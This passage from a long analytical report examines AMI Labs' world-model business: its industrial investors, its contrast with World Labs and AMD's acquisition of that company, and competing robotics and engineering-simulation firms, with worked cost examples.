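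Gill Pratt, who is Toyota Motor's chief scientist, the founding chief executive of Toyota Research Institute (TRI) and a Toyota Ventures board member, would be well placed to judge. In an *Automotive News* interview summarised in TRI's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers*, Pratt said that TRI's system can combine parts of a learned skill to handle a situation it wasn't trained on. That is close to what AMI promises. Toyota could reasonably treat AMI as insurance, a small payment to stay informed in case TRI's approach stops improving.

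### Samsung

AMI's announcement names the investor only as "Samsung", which could mean any of several companies. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) identifies it as Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips, phones and household appliances. Samsung seems not to have publicized the deal even in South Korea, where Asia Business Daily's *'AI Godfather' Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Secures $1 Billion Investment* attributed the news of its participation to Bloomberg.

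One of Samsung's laboratories helped develop LeWorldModel, a JEPA model, before AMI had released anything. As a prospective customer, Samsung therefore has people who can judge AMI's work properly, but they may also be able to build a small JEPA without AMI's help.

Chip plants are probably the best match for AMI's technology among the three companies' operations. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and the machines record temperatures, pressures and gas flows throughout. An etching machine, for example, removes a thin layer of material from a silicon wafer. The wafer's condition beforehand is the state, the machine's settings are the action, and the depth of the etched pattern is the result. The machine runs all day, and each measured wafer provides another training example for an action-conditioned model.

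Small improvements would also be worth a lot. A hypothetical plant making 100,000 wafers a month, each worth $5,000, would produce $500 million worth of wafers a month. If a larger share of usable chips raised the value of that output by 1%, the plant would bring in an extra $60 million a year. Gains of that size would explain why a chipmaker could afford a project that adapts a model to a single plant.

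Daws (2026), in *Samsung taps Mistral AI models for semiconductor manufacturing*, reported in September that Samsung would use models from Mistral, another Paris company, in chip manufacturing and engineering. Mistral is best known for LLMs, which can help engineers write code and search technical documents, so it may not be competing with AMI for the same job. But Mistral has a partnership covering Samsung's chip plants, whereas AMI so far has only a statement by LeCun.

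The Mistral models run on Samsung's premises. Chipmakers guard their production settings, and Samsung must also keep secret the designs of other companies whose chips it makes. AMI would probably have to install its model inside the plant too, instead of offering it over the internet. AMI's researchers might then be unable to take any of the data out of the plant.

A world model for a phone or a pair of smart glasses would have to be small enough to run on a battery. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, so some JEPA models may be small enough. But LeCun has also been talking to Meta, and he told *WIRED* that AMI's models could power assistants in Meta's smart glasses. That would be a problem for Samsung, which has been developing its own glasses with Google and would be sharing a supplier with a competitor.

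Samsung is also investing in robotics, and in 2025 it became the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean maker of robot arms and humanoids. AMI could test its planning methods on Rainbow's robots, and Samsung's factories could be their first customers. This is a plausible use of the stake, but neither AMI nor Samsung appears to have announced such work.

### Nvidia

Nvidia is AMI's investor, its likely supplier and one of its competitors. Bloomberg names the parent company, Nvidia Corp., as the investor.

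As a supplier, Nvidia benefits when any AI company raises a lot of money, because much of that money goes on chips. Suppose Nvidia had put $50 million into AMI, and AMI then spent $300 million over five years buying Nvidia chips or renting them from a cloud company. Nvidia would collect far more in sales than it had invested, even if its AMI shares became worthless. But AMI would probably have used Nvidia chips anyway, so most of those sales wouldn't be a return on the investment.

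AMI's method could either reduce or increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Generative world models are very good for Nvidia's business because they need so many chips. Odyssey needs a whole H200 for each user, so serving 10,000 people at once would take 10,000 chips, costing up to $400 million. A JEPA makes each prediction with much less computation, so a given job would need fewer chips. But a robot that plans each movement in a second might sell in large numbers, while one that takes four minutes never will. Every robot sold would need a chip, so Nvidia could also gain from AMI's method.

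Nvidia competes with AMI through Cosmos, a family of open world models it first released in January 2025. Cosmos models generate video of what might happen next, starting from text, pictures or earlier video. Developers can download them and train them further. A robotics company might use Cosmos to turn one recording of a warehouse into many, with different lighting or a box in the way, and then train its robot on all of them.

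Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president at Nvidia's Cosmos Lab, described world models to Goldman as a "generative training facility" and compared them to the simulated world in *The Matrix* where the hero learns kung fu. The robot practises inside the model and then works without it. In AMI's design, the machine keeps using the world model to check each plan before it moves.

Cosmos and a JEPA are different products, but AMI could use Cosmos to generate examples of rare events, such as a part slipping out of a gripper, for training a JEPA. The JEPA would also learn any mistakes in the generated physics, so AMI would have to check the JEPA against real recordings.

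Nvidia and AMI want the same result, though. Liu told Goldman that his "holy grail" was to teach robots new skills from a few examples and have them perform those skills consistently. AMI needs to do much the same thing to adapt its models to new customers cheaply. V-JEPA 2 beat a 2025 version of Cosmos in the robot-arm test, but that result is weak evidence of what Nvidia can do now.

AMI's harder problem is competing on price. Nvidia can give Cosmos away because people who use it need chips. AMI has no chips to sell, so its models will have to be clearly better than a free alternative or come with help that Nvidia doesn't offer. Adapting a model to one steelworks, for example, is slow work that a chip company may be happy to leave to others.

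Nvidia has also invested in other companies that build AI for physical machines, including the humanoid robot maker Figure AI and the self-driving company Wayve. Shimel lists Wayve, Nvidia and AMI among the companies competing to build world models. Nvidia gains whichever of them succeeds, provided that the winner uses its chips.

That last condition may be part of why Nvidia owns a stake. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs after a partnership that included tuning World Labs' models to run well on AMD chips (World Labs, 2026). A small investment won't prevent AMI from making a similar arrangement with AMD, but it gives Nvidia a reason to take part in AMI's discussions.

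Nvidia is both a shareholder in AMI and a competitor. Shareholders often receive information that the public doesn't, so Nvidia could learn early which industries AMI finds promising. AMI has less to lose from this than most startups, because it already publishes much of its research. But its customers' data isn't public, and a manufacturer would want a contract that kept its production records from all of AMI's shareholders.

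### The other industrial backers

Several of the less famous investors could open industries that Toyota and Samsung don't cover. The French Tech Journal's directory describes what each one does:

| Investor | Business behind it | Where AMI's models might be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault | Aviation and defence | Aircraft production and maintenance |
| Association Familiale Mulliez | The retailers Auchan and Decathlon | Warehouses and stock handling |
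| ZEBOX Ventures | The shipping and logistics group CMA CGM | Ships, ports and container handling |
| Sea | The online marketplace Shopee | Parcel sorting and delivery |

The last column is an inference from the businesses, since none of these investors has announced a project with AMI.

Dassault could help only partly with LeCun's favourite example, the aircraft engine, because its aviation company builds fighters and business jets but buys their engines from specialist manufacturers. Dassault could provide records of how engines behave in its aircraft and perhaps introduce AMI to the manufacturers. AMI would still need one of them to provide a test stand.

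Min Lin, who heads AMI's Singapore office, was previously a principal research scientist at Sea. According to an article on the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, LeCun said that the money from Sea and from Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, was important to AMI, and that AMI had "partners here and in Asia generally". He didn't name the partners.

SBVA has said more about its plans than any of the larger investors. It intends to connect AMI with Asian industry through proof-of-concept projects, which test whether a technology works before a company commits to it. One of the funds SBVA used to invest in AMI has money from Doosan, an industrial group whose businesses range from power equipment to robot arms, and from the online retailer Coupang. SBVA also wants the robotics and manufacturing startups it owns shares in to adopt world models early. So it may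 bring AMI an industrial trial sooner than Toyota or Samsung does, although its press release doesn't name a company that has agreed to one.

### From a stake to a signed contract

Three quite different kinds of evidence suggest that a company might become AMI's customer: it owns shares in AMI, someone at AMI has named it as a partner, or it has signed an agreement to test or buy something.

| Company | Owns shares | LeCun named it as an early partner | Contract or pilot made public |
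|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Yes, through Toyota Ventures | Yes | None known |
| Samsung | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | None known |

A company's stake in AMI is weak evidence that its factory managers want AMI's software. A venture fund can invest without asking them, and the people who approve investments rarely run production lines.

LeCun's remark in the interview excerpted on Slashdot, that AMI would first work with partners such as Toyota and Samsung, is better evidence. He presumably had some reason to pick those two from a long list of investors. But he was describing what AMI, the seller, intended to do. In another interview from the week of the launch, Tech Europe's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, LeCun was asked which customers and partners AMI had acquired, and said it was "still too early to give details". He said AMI was planning industrial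 partnerships in which it would share "selected research advances" with large companies, which sounds more like joint research than a sale.

The memoranda that AMI signed in October with G42 and Analog go further than anything public from Toyota or Samsung, though they probably don't oblige anyone to buy. It is a little surprising that two Abu Dhabi companies reached this stage first. But large manufacturers often keep trials secret, and AMI is still in its planned year of research, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that Toyota and Samsung have lost interest.

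A convincing announcement would specify the factory, the task and who was paying. The part of the company that signed it would also matter. An agreement with Toyota's manufacturing division would be good evidence of demand, unlike a second investment by Toyota Ventures.

### What AMI gains from investors who are also customers

LeCun had this kind of arrangement in mind before he left Meta. He told *WIRED* that he went to Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 and said he could develop world models "faster, cheaper, and better" elsewhere, partly because he could share the cost with other companies. A manufacturer might pay for some of the engineers, but its data could be worth more to AMI than its money, because AMI can't buy ten years of readings from a chip plant the way it can buy computing power from many suppliers.

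A customer that owns shares in AMI may also allow a second attempt after a failed trial, because it has a small financial interest in finding out what went wrong. An ordinary customer would probably end the trial and tell others that it failed.

AMI needs that patience because its models will fail in ways its researchers haven't thought of. Tests on real robots showed that V-JEPA 2 is sensitive to the position of its camera. A few months in a Toyota plant would probably reveal a dozen similar problems, such as reflections from wet paint or a jacket hung in front of the lens. Those discoveries would help AMI with every later customer.

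A well-regarded first customer would also make AMI's next sale easier. Other manufacturers have copied Toyota's factory methods for decades, so they would notice if Toyota paid for an AMI system and kept using it. They might discount the endorsement somewhat because Toyota Ventures would profit from AMI's success, but a stake of 1% or less would hardly justify disrupting a production line.

### How the same investors could hold AMI back

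Other carmakers may hesitate to give AMI their data if they think Toyota could learn from it. AMI could answer that Toyota Ventures owns too small a stake to demand access to that data. It could also point to its other investors. According to the French Tech Journal's directory, they include 1st Kind, which invests for the Peugeot family, a large shareholder in the rival carmaker Stellantis. One of the individual investors, Anshul Agarwal, is a managing director at LG's venture capital arm, and LG competes with Samsung in televisions and appliances.

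Having rivals on both sides makes AMI look less like anyone's captive supplier. It also gives each of them someone to worry about.

Toyota or Samsung might ask for exclusivity in return for data, and AMI would have to be careful about the price. Suppose it had a model for inspecting welds that it could sell to ten carmakers for $8 million each, and that adapting the model cost $5 million each time. It would earn:

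10 × ($8 million − $5 million) = $30 million

Toyota would have to pay $35 million, more than four times the normal price, for AMI to earn as much from making it the only carmaker with the model as from selling to other carmakers too. Early on, no other carmakers will be waiting to buy, so AMI could find a much lower offer attractive. It has already signed one exclusive partnership, with Nabla.

Even without exclusivity, a large first customer tends to shape the product. Toyota's engineers would ask for features that suited Toyota's robots, software and way of working. AMI's small team could spend two years meeting those requests and end up with a system that worked very well for Toyota but needed rebuilding for everyone else. Adapting the model to each new customer would then remain expensive.

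Having Toyota and Samsung as shareholders also carries a risk for AMI. If they looked closely at its models and then bought something else, other manufacturers could conclude that the models weren't good enough. People would be more likely to notice than if an ordinary startup lost a sale, because AMI publicly named both companies before it had a product.

The most serious conflict is over data. AMI's universal world model would have to learn from many sites, and the partners with the best data are the least likely to let it leave their premises. Samsung might let AMI train a model inside its plant but forbid AMI to use that model elsewhere, since the model's parameters could reveal something about how Samsung makes its chips.

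AMI would still learn from such a project which sensors matter, how much data a plant needs and which training tasks keep a JEPA from ignoring the machinery. It could use that knowledge for the next customer, but it would have to train much of the next model from scratch. To avoid this, AMI and its first partners have to agree before the work starts on the improvements AMI may keep. Those partners are far larger than AMI and will be less dependent on the deal at that point.

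## How does AMI's route differ from World Labs' creative tools?

World Labs sells software that builds 3D scenes for people to look at and move through, while AMI wants to sell predictions that a machine can act on. World Labs, based in San Francisco, was founded in 2024 and had a product on sale within two years. In November 2026 the chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of the company for about $8.2 billion in stock.

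World Labs' best-known founder is Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that helped start the deep learning boom. Like LeCun, she thinks AI needs to learn about the physical world as well as text, but they disagree about what a model should output.

### What World Labs sells

World Labs' first product, Marble, went on general sale in November 2025. It turns text, photographs or a video into a 3D scene. Someone who uploads a photo of a kitchen can turn around inside the scene and see the wall behind the camera, which Marble generates because the photo doesn't show it.

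A newer model, Atlas, followed on 12 November 2026 and is due to power future versions of Marble. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single model trained on text, images, video and 3D data. It can produce up to a minute of video along a camera path the user designs. Chisel, one of the tools built on it, lets users lay out walls and furniture as plain shapes and then describe what they should look like.

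Most of World Labs' early customers do creative work. Film directors use its scenes to choose camera angles and capture still images, according to *Announcing the World API*. Fenestra, a design platform, uses the same service to turn architects' sketches into spaces that clients can walk through. Game developers can export scenes to their own software.

Marble is cheap to try. At launch, it had a free plan and paid plans of up to $95 a month. Developers who want to build Marble into their own products buy separate credits from World Labs at $1 for 1,250, with a minimum purchase of $5. Atlas had no full public price list in mid-November. In *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, Foroudian (2026) mentions reports of $5 for a complete scene and 50 cents for a minute of live exploration, but could not confirm either price.

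### How Gaussian splats represent a scene

Marble represents a scene as Gaussian splats, which are soft, partly transparent blobs of colour. A detailed scene can contain a million or more. Each blob has a position, a size, a tilt, a colour and an opacity, and it fades away from its centre along a bell curve. For a round blob:

opacity at distance d = α × e^(−d²/2σ²)

Here α is the opacity at the centre and σ sets the blob's size. At a distance of σ from the centre, the opacity is 61% of α, and at 2σ it is 14%. Stretched blobs, which suit flat surfaces such as walls, have a different σ in each direction.

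To draw one pixel, the computer finds the blobs along that line of sight and mixes their colours, starting with the nearest. Suppose the line passes through a red blob that is 60% opaque there, then a blue one that is 50% opaque, and ends at a solid white one. Their shares of the pixel's colour are:

red: 0.6

blue: (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2

white: (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.2

A graphics chip can do this for every pixel fast enough for a person to walk through the scene. People usually make splats by photographing a place from many angles and adjusting the blobs until the drawn views match the photos. World Labs' models can produce them from a single picture.

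Splats record what a place looks like, but not where one object ends and the next begins, how heavy anything is or which way a door opens. Games and physics simulators also need solid surfaces, so World Labs offers a tool that converts splats into a mesh, a surface made of small polygons. Users can export splats, meshes, still images and video clips.

Scale is another problem for simulation. World Labs exports splats in arbitrary units and supplies a factor for converting them to metres. If a table is 1.5 units high and the factor is 0.5, the real height is 0.75 metres. If an engineer forgot to convert, the simulated table would be twice as tall, and a cup would take 0.55 seconds to fall from it instead of 0.39. A robot that practised catching the cup would learn the wrong timing, though a film director might never notice the error.

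### Similar funding, different businesses

World Labs announced a $1 billion funding round in February 2026, weeks before AMI announced its $1.03 billion. Autodesk, which makes design software for architects, engineers and animators, contributed $200 million of it. Many of Autodesk's customers already work in 3D daily, so the partnership could give World Labs a ready-made sales channel. AMI's industrial investors can offer it factories to learn from, but no sales channel as convenient.

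World Labs' other investors included AMD, Nvidia and Sea, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD. Nvidia and Sea also bought stakes in AMI.

| | World Labs | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Scenes and video that people can see | Predicted representations, used to choose actions |
| Main buyers | Film-makers, designers, game developers | Manufacturers, robot makers, healthcare companies |
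| First sale | Within two years of founding | None yet, and no date given |
| Cost of an error | Usually another attempt | Possibly a damaged machine or an injury |
| Data from use | Prompts, photos, edits and the scenes people keep | Sensor readings, actions and their results |

The consequences of an error explain much of the difference in speed. If each attempt at a scene costs $1 and only one in five is good enough, a designer pays $5 on average for a usable scene. That is still far cheaper than building one by hand, so World Labs could sell a model that failed most of the time.

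Now suppose a furnace controller makes a serious mistake only once in 10,000 actions, and each mistake costs $500,000. The expected cost is $50 per action, or $14,400 a day if the controller acts every five minutes. AMI therefore has to meet a much higher standard than World Labs' creative tools do before its first customer can use the product, and it has to prove that it has met it.

World Labs' customers also do most of the adaptation themselves, by typing a description or uploading photos. Serving one more customer therefore costs World Labs little beyond computing, whereas AMI may have to send engineers to every plant. But each AMI contract could be large. World Labs would need 1.6 million of its $5 minimum purchases to match one $8 million industrial contract.

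World Labs should get data from everyday use sooner than AMI and from many more people, although its contracts with customers determine what it may use for training. Those data mostly show which scenes people find convincing. An industrial customer's records of actions and their results are more useful for control, but a customer such as Samsung might not let AMI take them away.

### World Labs wants robotics customers too

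AMI and World Labs differ more in their current positions, industrial control and creative tools respectively, than in their ambitions. The Atlas announcement says that world models should "help robots plan actions", an aim that would also fit AMI. World Labs has also been linked with SceniX, whose acquisition Li discussed in a July 2026 interview about using simulation to train robots.

World Labs promotes Atlas for "real-to-sim" work, in which engineers turn a real place into a simulation. An engineer might film a workbench, have Atlas reconstruct it, load the result into a physics simulator, and add each object's weight and friction. A robot could then practise there thousands of times without breaking anything before trying the real bench.

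This only works if the reconstruction matches the real place. In one of World Labs' demonstrations, Atlas generated an aerial view from a single photo of a garden. It reproduced the garden accurately but invented the rest. With a second photo, it also got the neighbouring cottage right, but it still made up the main house until it received a third. World Labs says two or three photos are typically enough for a faithful result, and Atlas can use more than a hundred.

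A film-maker may want a model to invent a house, but an invented shelf above a workbench is a hazard, because a robot that has practised with the shelf 5 centimetres too low may hit the real one. The mistake does no harm until the real robot runs. Engineers can catch many such errors by running the robot slowly at first, so an error in robot simulation is more serious than one in a game but less serious than one in a model of a furnace.

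In design, too, a wrong window in an architect's first sketch hardly matters, but a builder who ordered glass from a generated floor plan could waste thousands of dollars. Foroudian sensibly recommends Atlas for early-stage work rather than final deliverables until customers have tested its cost and accuracy.

The clearest remaining difference is that a robot would practise in World Labs' scenes before it starts work, while AMI's model would stay in use afterwards. AMI differs from Nvidia's Cosmos in the same way. A factory could reasonably buy from both AMI and World Labs, but the two could still compete for the same budget, since a robot that had practised enough in simulation might not need AMI's planner.

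### Should a world model produce something people can see?

LeCun objects to generative models partly because he thinks a good video doesn't prove that a model can predict what an action will cause. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in February 2024, he argued that generating video is a very different task, because the system only has to produce one of many plausible videos.

Suppose a hand pushes a cup towards the edge of a table, 10 centimetres away. A video of this can look realistic whether the cup stops on the table or falls. A robot needs a model that predicts that the cup will stay on the table after a 5-centimetre push and fall after a 15-centimetre one. One realistic video can't show that the model would predict both outcomes correctly.

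Atlas responds to one kind of action, because the user chooses where the camera goes and Atlas generates the view from there. Moving a camera doesn't change anything in the room, so a model can become excellent at this by learning geometry, without learning how a cup responds to a push. Atlas can also show a video of a moving scene from a new angle, but the events still come from the original recording. Predicting what would have happened if someone had acted differently is a harder problem.

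Li and LeCun are rivals, but their views of world models overlap. In an essay published in November 2025, she wrote that a world model should generate consistent worlds, accept many kinds of input and predict the next state from an action. LeCun defines a world model by that last ability, but Li also wants the model to produce a world that people can explore.

An explicit 3D scene has practical advantages. A designer who sees a wall in the wrong place can move it, and other software can measure, light or edit the scene. A person can't tell that a pump is missing by looking at LeWorldModel's 192 numbers. A visible scene is also a product in itself. AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, written before the takeover, argues that the technology speeds up creative work today and lays the foundation for training robots in simulation later.

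LeCun has the better argument about planning. V-JEPA 2 evaluated 8,000 candidate actions for each movement of a robot's hand, too many for a person to check by watching a video of each one. Generating that many videos would also be slow, as Meta's test of Cosmos showed.

LeCun's argument hardly affects World Labs' current business. He wants a model to ignore the exact position of each splinter when a glass breaks, but a film director pays for that visual detail. Li's approach also suits simulation, where engineers can inspect a scene before a robot uses it.

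It is less clear whether a model that learns to generate scenes will eventually learn dynamics too. A fair test would give Atlas and a JEPA the same robot recordings, then have each plan the same arm's movements. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and Meta's comparison with Cosmos is the closest to it.

### What AMD bought

World Labs announced its sale to AMD on 28 September 2026. The deal closed on 13 November, and AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners, according to a regulatory filing (cited in Kwon, 2026, *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*). It was AMD's second-largest acquisition (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*).

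Li became AMD's chief scientist and reports directly to its chief executive, Lisa Su. AMD wanted an in-house team to develop AI models, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). The researchers will continue to build world models and will also tell AMD's engineers what future models are likely to need from chips, software and complete computer systems. Su said AMD had to "optimize compute platforms and models together".

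World Labs said it was selling because it needed to grow and get "closer to the hardware". Li's complaint in the headline of Dina (2026), *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*, makes sense for a company whose product requires so much computing. The deal also gives AMD world models to compete with Nvidia's, although Singal (2026), in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, expected it to narrow Nvidia's lead only "a little".

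### What the price says about AMI

AMD valued World Labs at $8.2 billion, 1.8 times the $4.53 billion that AMI was worth after its March round. If a buyer paid that much for AMI, and AMI had issued no more shares since that round, the March investors would make a profit of about 80%, even if no factory had ever used AMI's models.

The price shows that a large chip company was willing to pay billions of dollars for a respected world-model team. AMI has such a team too, so its investors may be able to get their money back even if it sells nothing to industry.

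The price AMD paid for World Labs is very weak evidence about JEPA, because World Labs generates visible scenes and none of AMD's stated reasons for the purchase involved a comparison with LeCun's method. It isn't good evidence of demand for Marble either, because those reasons were about research and chips rather than World Labs' sales. AMD also had more reason to buy World Labs than most other buyers would have had, since it already owned part of the company and had worked with it for about a year. AMD paid in shares, so a 20% fall in its share price would reduce the value of the payment to about $6.6 billion.

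The sale may matter more to AMI for the competition it brings than for what it suggests about AMI's value. World Labs said that it and AMD were committed to "widely accessible open models". AMI could then face free world models from two chip companies, at least in robotics. Process control looks safer because it needs slow work at each plant.

AMD also has contacts at some of the same customers. Su visited South Korea in October and met the head of Samsung's chip division. Kwon reports industry speculation that the trip was partly to discuss AI for robots and other machines with Korean companies. AMD announced no such project, and it has plenty of other business with Samsung, which makes memory chips. But Samsung, one of the two companies LeCun named as early partners, can now easily ask AMD for a world model as well.

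## Who already sells to these buyers, and what would AMI have to offer?

Both of AMI's main markets already have suppliers. In robotics, the American startup Skild AI reports annualised revenue of $100 million, and robots running Google's model have sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. In industry, companies such as Siemens and Dassault Systèmes have sold design, simulation and control software to engine makers and chemical plants for decades. AMI's best openings are robot jobs that change too often for people to teach each one, and industrial processes that engineers can't describe well in equations. Even there, a buyer would want much more evidence than a research paper before letting a learned model control its equipment.

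### How vision-language-action models work

Google and the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence both offer vision-language-action (VLA) models. These take camera images, a written instruction and the current position of the robot's joints, and output the next movements directly:

next movements = π(images, instruction, joint positions)

Here π is the trained model. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it connects the word "bracket" with what brackets look like. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. If the person moved the robot's hand 3 centimetres to the left and the model's output was 1 centimetre, training moves the output closer to 3.

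A VLA learns what a skilled operator would do next, but its training doesn't require it to predict how that movement will affect the bracket. It is much faster than the kind of planner AMI is developing because it can produce a short sequence of movements in one go, without first comparing thousands of plans.

### Google, Skild and Physical Intelligence

Google released its most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the model's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task.

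The same report describes a trial that matters more to AMI. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, an Apptronik humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One Google model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the robot's arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time.

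Google didn't publish the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept pace with the line. The 96% success rate could also refer to either single brackets or full containers of ten. If each bracket was a separate attempt, all ten would be right only 66% of the time (0.96^10). If each full container was an attempt, the robot handled single brackets correctly about 99.6% of the time. The first result would keep a worker busy fixing mistakes, while the second might be good enough to use.

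Skild has gone furthest commercially. It now has more than 60 corporate customers, up from eight earlier in 2026, and they use its software on hundreds of robots, according to The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. The $100 million is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, which works out to roughly $8.3 million a month. Skild's revenue for 2025 was about $30 million. The Robot Report lists warehouses, deliveries, security patrols, data centres and construction among Skild's deployments.

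If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 robots, Skild's annualised revenue is more than $100,000 per robot. That is a lot for software alone, and some of the revenue may come from equipment, engineering work or the robotics automation business that Skild bought from Zebra Technologies in April. AMI therefore can't assume that a factory would pay that much per robot for a model alone.

Physical Intelligence has impressive technology but had no revenue by October 2026, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). On 13 October it opened its models to outside developers. A developer uploads recordings from its own robot and trains a Physical Intelligence model on them. The model then runs on Physical Intelligence's computers and controls the robot over the internet.

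Early uses go beyond handling cups and boxes in a laboratory. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah filling a dump truck with nobody inside the loader, during a commercial job. A robot maker called Almond used the service for four days and got its robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. The seller chose these examples and gives no failure rates, but they show outside companies adapting a general model to their own machines.

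Physical Intelligence also acknowledges that adapting a universal model to each customer is expensive, writing that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". The cost may stay high, but Physical Intelligence wants other companies to pay it. AMI could do the same in robotics by selling to robot makers and integrators (firms that install automation) instead of sending its own engineers to every factory.

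All these companies are trying to automate jobs that vary too much for a conventional robot program. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes work in which the robot and its surroundings stay mostly the same but packages arrive in different positions or cables bend differently each time. Such work is common in factories and warehouses and is still expensive to automate, because engineers have to assemble separate systems for seeing, gripping, planning and recovering from mistakes.

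Lorica also raises the possibility that AI could do more of that engineering. If LLM-based tools could write and test a good conventional robot program in a day, a factory might not need a robot that plans with a world model. AMI would then lose some customers to tools built on language models, which LeCun considers helpless in the physical world.

### LeCun's criticism of VLA models, and the reply

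At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that no humanoid robot company had "any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful". According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), an unofficial summary of the talk, he thought the robots' acrobatics were planned in advance and that VLA models would work only for narrow tasks. The summary says he compared VLA models to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from rules specialists wrote by hand. Expert systems were useful, but covering every situation with rules cost too much.

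His alternative example was a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table on the first try. The child can predict what will happen to a stack of plates and doesn't need hundreds of demonstrations.

Gamble sees two problems with VLA models. Good demonstrations are scarce, because the number of robots and skilled operators a company has limits how many hours it can record. What a model learns also tends to be tied to one robot's body, so a skill learned on one arm needs a lot of adaptation before it works on another. Gamble expects both problems to be smaller for a world model.

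The cost of the first problem depends on how often a factory changes its tasks. If teaching a robot a new task took 100 hours of demonstrations at $100 an hour, it would cost $10,000. A factory that did this once a year would have little reason to pay AMI to avoid it. A packaging company with a new task every week would spend $520,000 a year and could afford to pay AMI well for a robot that needed only a photograph of the goal.

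VLA developers have made progress on the second problem. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade robots, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Engineers had trained the model on the industrial arms, but only for other jobs. Critics of VLA models consider this kind of transfer difficult, though one example from the developer doesn't show how often it works.

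In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence's researchers attribute this sort of progress to training on many tasks and conditions, which they argue helps a model cope with new ones. Skild's S1 model can also learn a job from one video of a person doing it, according to The Next Web. Skild reports a 96% success rate on tasks the model has seen and 66% on those it hasn't.

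LeCun's claim about usefulness now looks too strong, since more than 60 companies have found a use for Skild's robots. His claim about understanding is harder to settle, because a robot may handle a new part by predicting how it will move, or merely because the part resembles one in its training data. Engineers could test this with two boxes that look identical but have different weights. A robot that adjusted its grip after the heavier box began to slip would have learned something useful about physics. AMI would do well to publish a comparison with the leading VLA models on such a test, because a higher score on tasks those models already do well would give a buyer less reason to switch.

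### What engineering software already does for an engine maker

PhysicsX, a London company, is AMI's most direct competitor for the kind of work in LeCun's aircraft engine example. PhysicsX (2026) announced in June that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of about $2.4 billion. The company began with a group of former Formula 1 engineers, according to FW.MEDIA's *PhysicsX lève 255 millions d'euros* (2026).

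To test a turbine blade on a computer, engineers normally divide the air around it into millions of small cells and solve equations for the flow through each one. This can take hours or days. PhysicsX trains AI models to predict the result in seconds. If one conventional simulation takes ten hours, testing 1,000 shapes on one computer would take about 417 days. A trained model that needed five seconds per shape would finish in about 83 minutes. The engineers would still have to run some full simulations to train the model and to check the best designs.

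PhysicsX predicts how a physical system will behave, mostly to help engineers design it. An engineer changes the shape of a blade and sees the predicted effect, whereas AMI wants a machine to choose its own next action. PhysicsX can also get data more easily, because a customer can run more simulations whenever the model needs more examples. AMI would need recordings from real engines, which are much harder to get.

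The two businesses may not stay separate. PhysicsX says its software also supports digital twins of equipment in operation. It has customers in aerospace, chips, cars, energy and materials, and says its revenue doubled in a year, though it gives no amount. Nvidia and Temasek have invested in both PhysicsX and AMI. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Backs $2.4 Billion Startup Building AI for Manufacturing* (2026) describes a crowded field and names Jeff Bezos as another competitor. Bezos has also invested in AMI, Physical Intelligence and Skild.

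Siemens and Dassault Systèmes already sell much of what an engine maker needs for conventional engineering. Their programs let engineers draw each part, calculate stresses and airflow, and track every design change. Dassault Systèmes and its rival Ansys have dominated engineering simulation for decades, according to Leodex's *PhysicsX raises $300M Series C at $2.4B valuation for physics-informed AI*. Dassault Systèmes has annual revenue of about €6 billion, and Siemens, which also makes trains and electrical equipment, has more than ten times that.

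A digital twin continues this work after the engine enters service by combining the design with records from that particular engine. Suppose a blade should last 20,000 flights under standard conditions, but an airline flies from hot airports, where each flight causes 1.3 times the normal wear. After 10,000 flights, the blade has as much wear as it would after 13,000 standard flights. The twin would estimate that it has 7,000 standard flights left, or about 5,400 from those airports, and the airline could plan its replacement.

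AMI would have to improve on that estimate. It might do so by finding a pattern, across hundreds of sensors, that engineers hadn't included in their wear calculation. But the engine maker would probably add AMI's prediction to its existing twin rather than replace the twin, which draws on decades of knowledge about metals and heat.

Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault, one of AMI's investors, is also the largest shareholder in Dassault Systèmes. The group could introduce the two companies and help AMI sell its models through software that engineers already use, but it would have less reason to help AMI replace that software.

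### What a chemical plant already has

In a chemical plant, simple controllers hold each temperature, pressure and flow near its target. Above them, many large plants use model predictive control, which tests possible settings in a model before choosing one. Above that, engineers use a digital twin of the plant to choose production levels or try out a change in raw materials.

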